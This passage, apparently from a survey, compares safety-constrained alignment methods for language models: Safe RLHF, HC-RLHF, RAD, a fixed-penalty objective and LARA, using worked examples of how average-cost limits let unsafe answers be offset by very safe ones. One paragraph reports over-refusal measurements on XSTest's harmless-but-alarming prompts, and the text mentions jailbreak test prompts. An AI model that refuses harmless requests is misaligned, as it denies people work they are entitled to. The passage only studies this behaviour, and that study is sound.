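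They also report that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words. It rated a refusal as unsafe when the refusal called the request "dangerous and unethical". In a test on 1,000 prompts, the cost model accepted only 94 of Safe RLHF's answers, while human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe. In Peng and colleagues' test, however, the published Safe RLHF cost model accepted 90.6% of the published model's answers. The prompts differed, but such a large gap suggests that the ratings depend heavily on the test set or the threshold.

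### High-confidence limits

Other researchers kept the average limit but tried to enforce it more reliably. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, point out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets its limit on new prompts. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts for a final test. It computes an upper bound on the model's true average cost, at a chosen confidence level such as 90%, and returns the model only if the bound meets the limit. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

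The guarantee covers the average, so it does not prevent compensation. Suppose that half of a model's answers cost −10 and half cost 5, and that the test uses 4,000 answers. The standard deviation is 7.5, so the 90% upper bound is about

−2.5 + 1.28 × 7.5/√4,000 ≈ −2.35.

The model passes comfortably, although half of its answers are unsafe.

During training, HC-RLHF makes the limit stricter by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average. With batches of 64 answers and the settings that Chittepu and colleagues recommend, the model in the example would fail this limit. But the added term allows for sampling error, so it shrinks as batches grow. It also penalizes an answer far below the average as much as one equally far above it.

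In one run at each of five limits from 0 down to −12, HC-RLHF met every limit, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. GPT-4 compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, and it judged HC-RLHF's answer more helpful on 55 and Safe RLHF's on 30.

However, the researchers trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used to set the zero point. The model would fit those comparisons equally well if every cost were 3 points higher, or if all the costs for one prompt were raised and all those for another lowered. So although HC-RLHF can certify with high confidence that the average cost is below zero, nothing in the cost model's training makes zero the border between safe and unsafe answers.

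*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the average more directly, arguing that it can miss rare catastrophic failures. Its method, RAD, compares whole distributions of costs using *first-order stochastic dominance*, which requires that the model be no more likely than a benchmark to exceed any given cost. A model whose cost is −10 half the time and 5 the other half has a better average than a benchmark that always costs −2, but it fails the condition because its cost exceeds zero half the time and the benchmark's never does. The protection depends on the benchmark. If the benchmark is unsafe in 5% of its answers, the model can be unsafe in 5% too. RAD can also give more weight to the worst outcomes.

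### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit and colleagues dispense with the adjustable multiplier and maximize

average reward − λ × max(average cost − limit, 0)

with a fixed λ. This resembles RePO's formula, but it takes the positive part after averaging. Costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, so with a limit of zero the penalty is zero.

Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit. They also state that it exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ ≥ R/ε, where R is the largest absolute value a reward can have, because a policy gains from exceeding the limit only if the extra reward outweighs the penalty. But the theorem allows rewards from −R to R, so the extra reward can be as high as 2R, and λ has to be at least 2R/ε. They chose a moderate λ by experiment without using R, so the bound doesn't describe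 the model they trained.

Human judges compared answers from Pandit and colleagues' model with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts. They preferred the new model 677 times to 455 for harmlessness and 602 times to 503 for helpfulness. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, the new cost model classified 14 of the new model's answers as unsafe, compared with 98 of Safe RLHF's. Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model and the penalty together, so these results do not show which change helped.

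They also provide the only direct evidence on over-refusal among these studies. XSTest's 450 prompts include 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous. By human judgement, Safe RLHF answered 221 of the 250 appropriately and the new model answered 225, so the new model refused no more harmless requests than Safe RLHF did. But both methods limit only the average. Peng and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o used mostly prompts that invite harm, so they don't show whether a penalty on each unsafe answer makes a model refuse harmless requests.

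### Choosing answers without retraining

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and apply the trade-off when it answers. LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), has the model write several answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc. It uses a small set of prompts to find the λ, which the paper calls a "shadow price for harmfulness", at which the average cost just meets the limit.

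For Llama3.2-3B, the weight on cost was 0.6, so an answer's score is its reward minus 0.6 times its cost. A harmful answer with a reward of 4 and a cost of 5 scores 1, while a refusal with a reward of 0 and a cost of −1 scores 0.6. The method therefore returns the harmful answer. If all the answers the model wrote are unsafe, the method returns an unsafe one however high the weight is.

In tests on 1,024 prompts, LARA did best of the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness overall. According to the reward and cost models used for grading, raising λ to 2 reduced helpfulness and improved safety only slightly. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, ratings hardly changed between λ = 0 and λ = 2. The researchers attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for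 the grading models. It is also possible that raising λ changed the cost scores without making the answers much safer.

### The case for an average

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that the original problem is hard to solve with neural networks because the cost of every possible response would have to stay below zero. Such a limit may be unattainable, because language models normally give every possible text some positive probability and so cannot completely rule out unsafe answers. If no policy satisfies the limit, the maximum in Peng and colleagues' theorem is infinite for every policy, and the formula can't be used to choose the best one. Peng and colleagues call the search for a model that is safe on every answer "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)".

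A limit on the average cost is much easier to handle because the average is a linear function of the probabilities that the policy gives to each answer. If some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit, then some fixed λ turns the constrained problem into maximizing r − λc, apart from the penalty for drifting away from the original model. The average cost never rises as λ increases, so LARA can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval. RePO cannot do this, and its λ only goes up, because the average of {c}⁺ is never below zero and so no policy can get below a limit of zero.

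Pandit and colleagues add that limits on every answer are "brittle", since the worst violation would drive training. Errors in the cost model make this worse, because a single harmless answer wrongly given a positive cost would count as a failure.

These arguments support using an average, but not one that counts safe answers as negative harm. The average of {c}⁺ is also linear in the policy's probabilities, and a designer could limit it to a small positive number such as 0.05. Policies could then stay strictly below the limit, so the same methods would work, and very safe answers would contribute nothing. That limit would allow one answer in 100 with a cost of 5, or five in 100 with a cost of 1. A designer who cares only about how often the model is unsafe could instead limit the share of answers with a positive cost, which is also linear. The designer would then have to state how many unsafe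 answers are acceptable, which can't be worked out from an average cost of −2.5.
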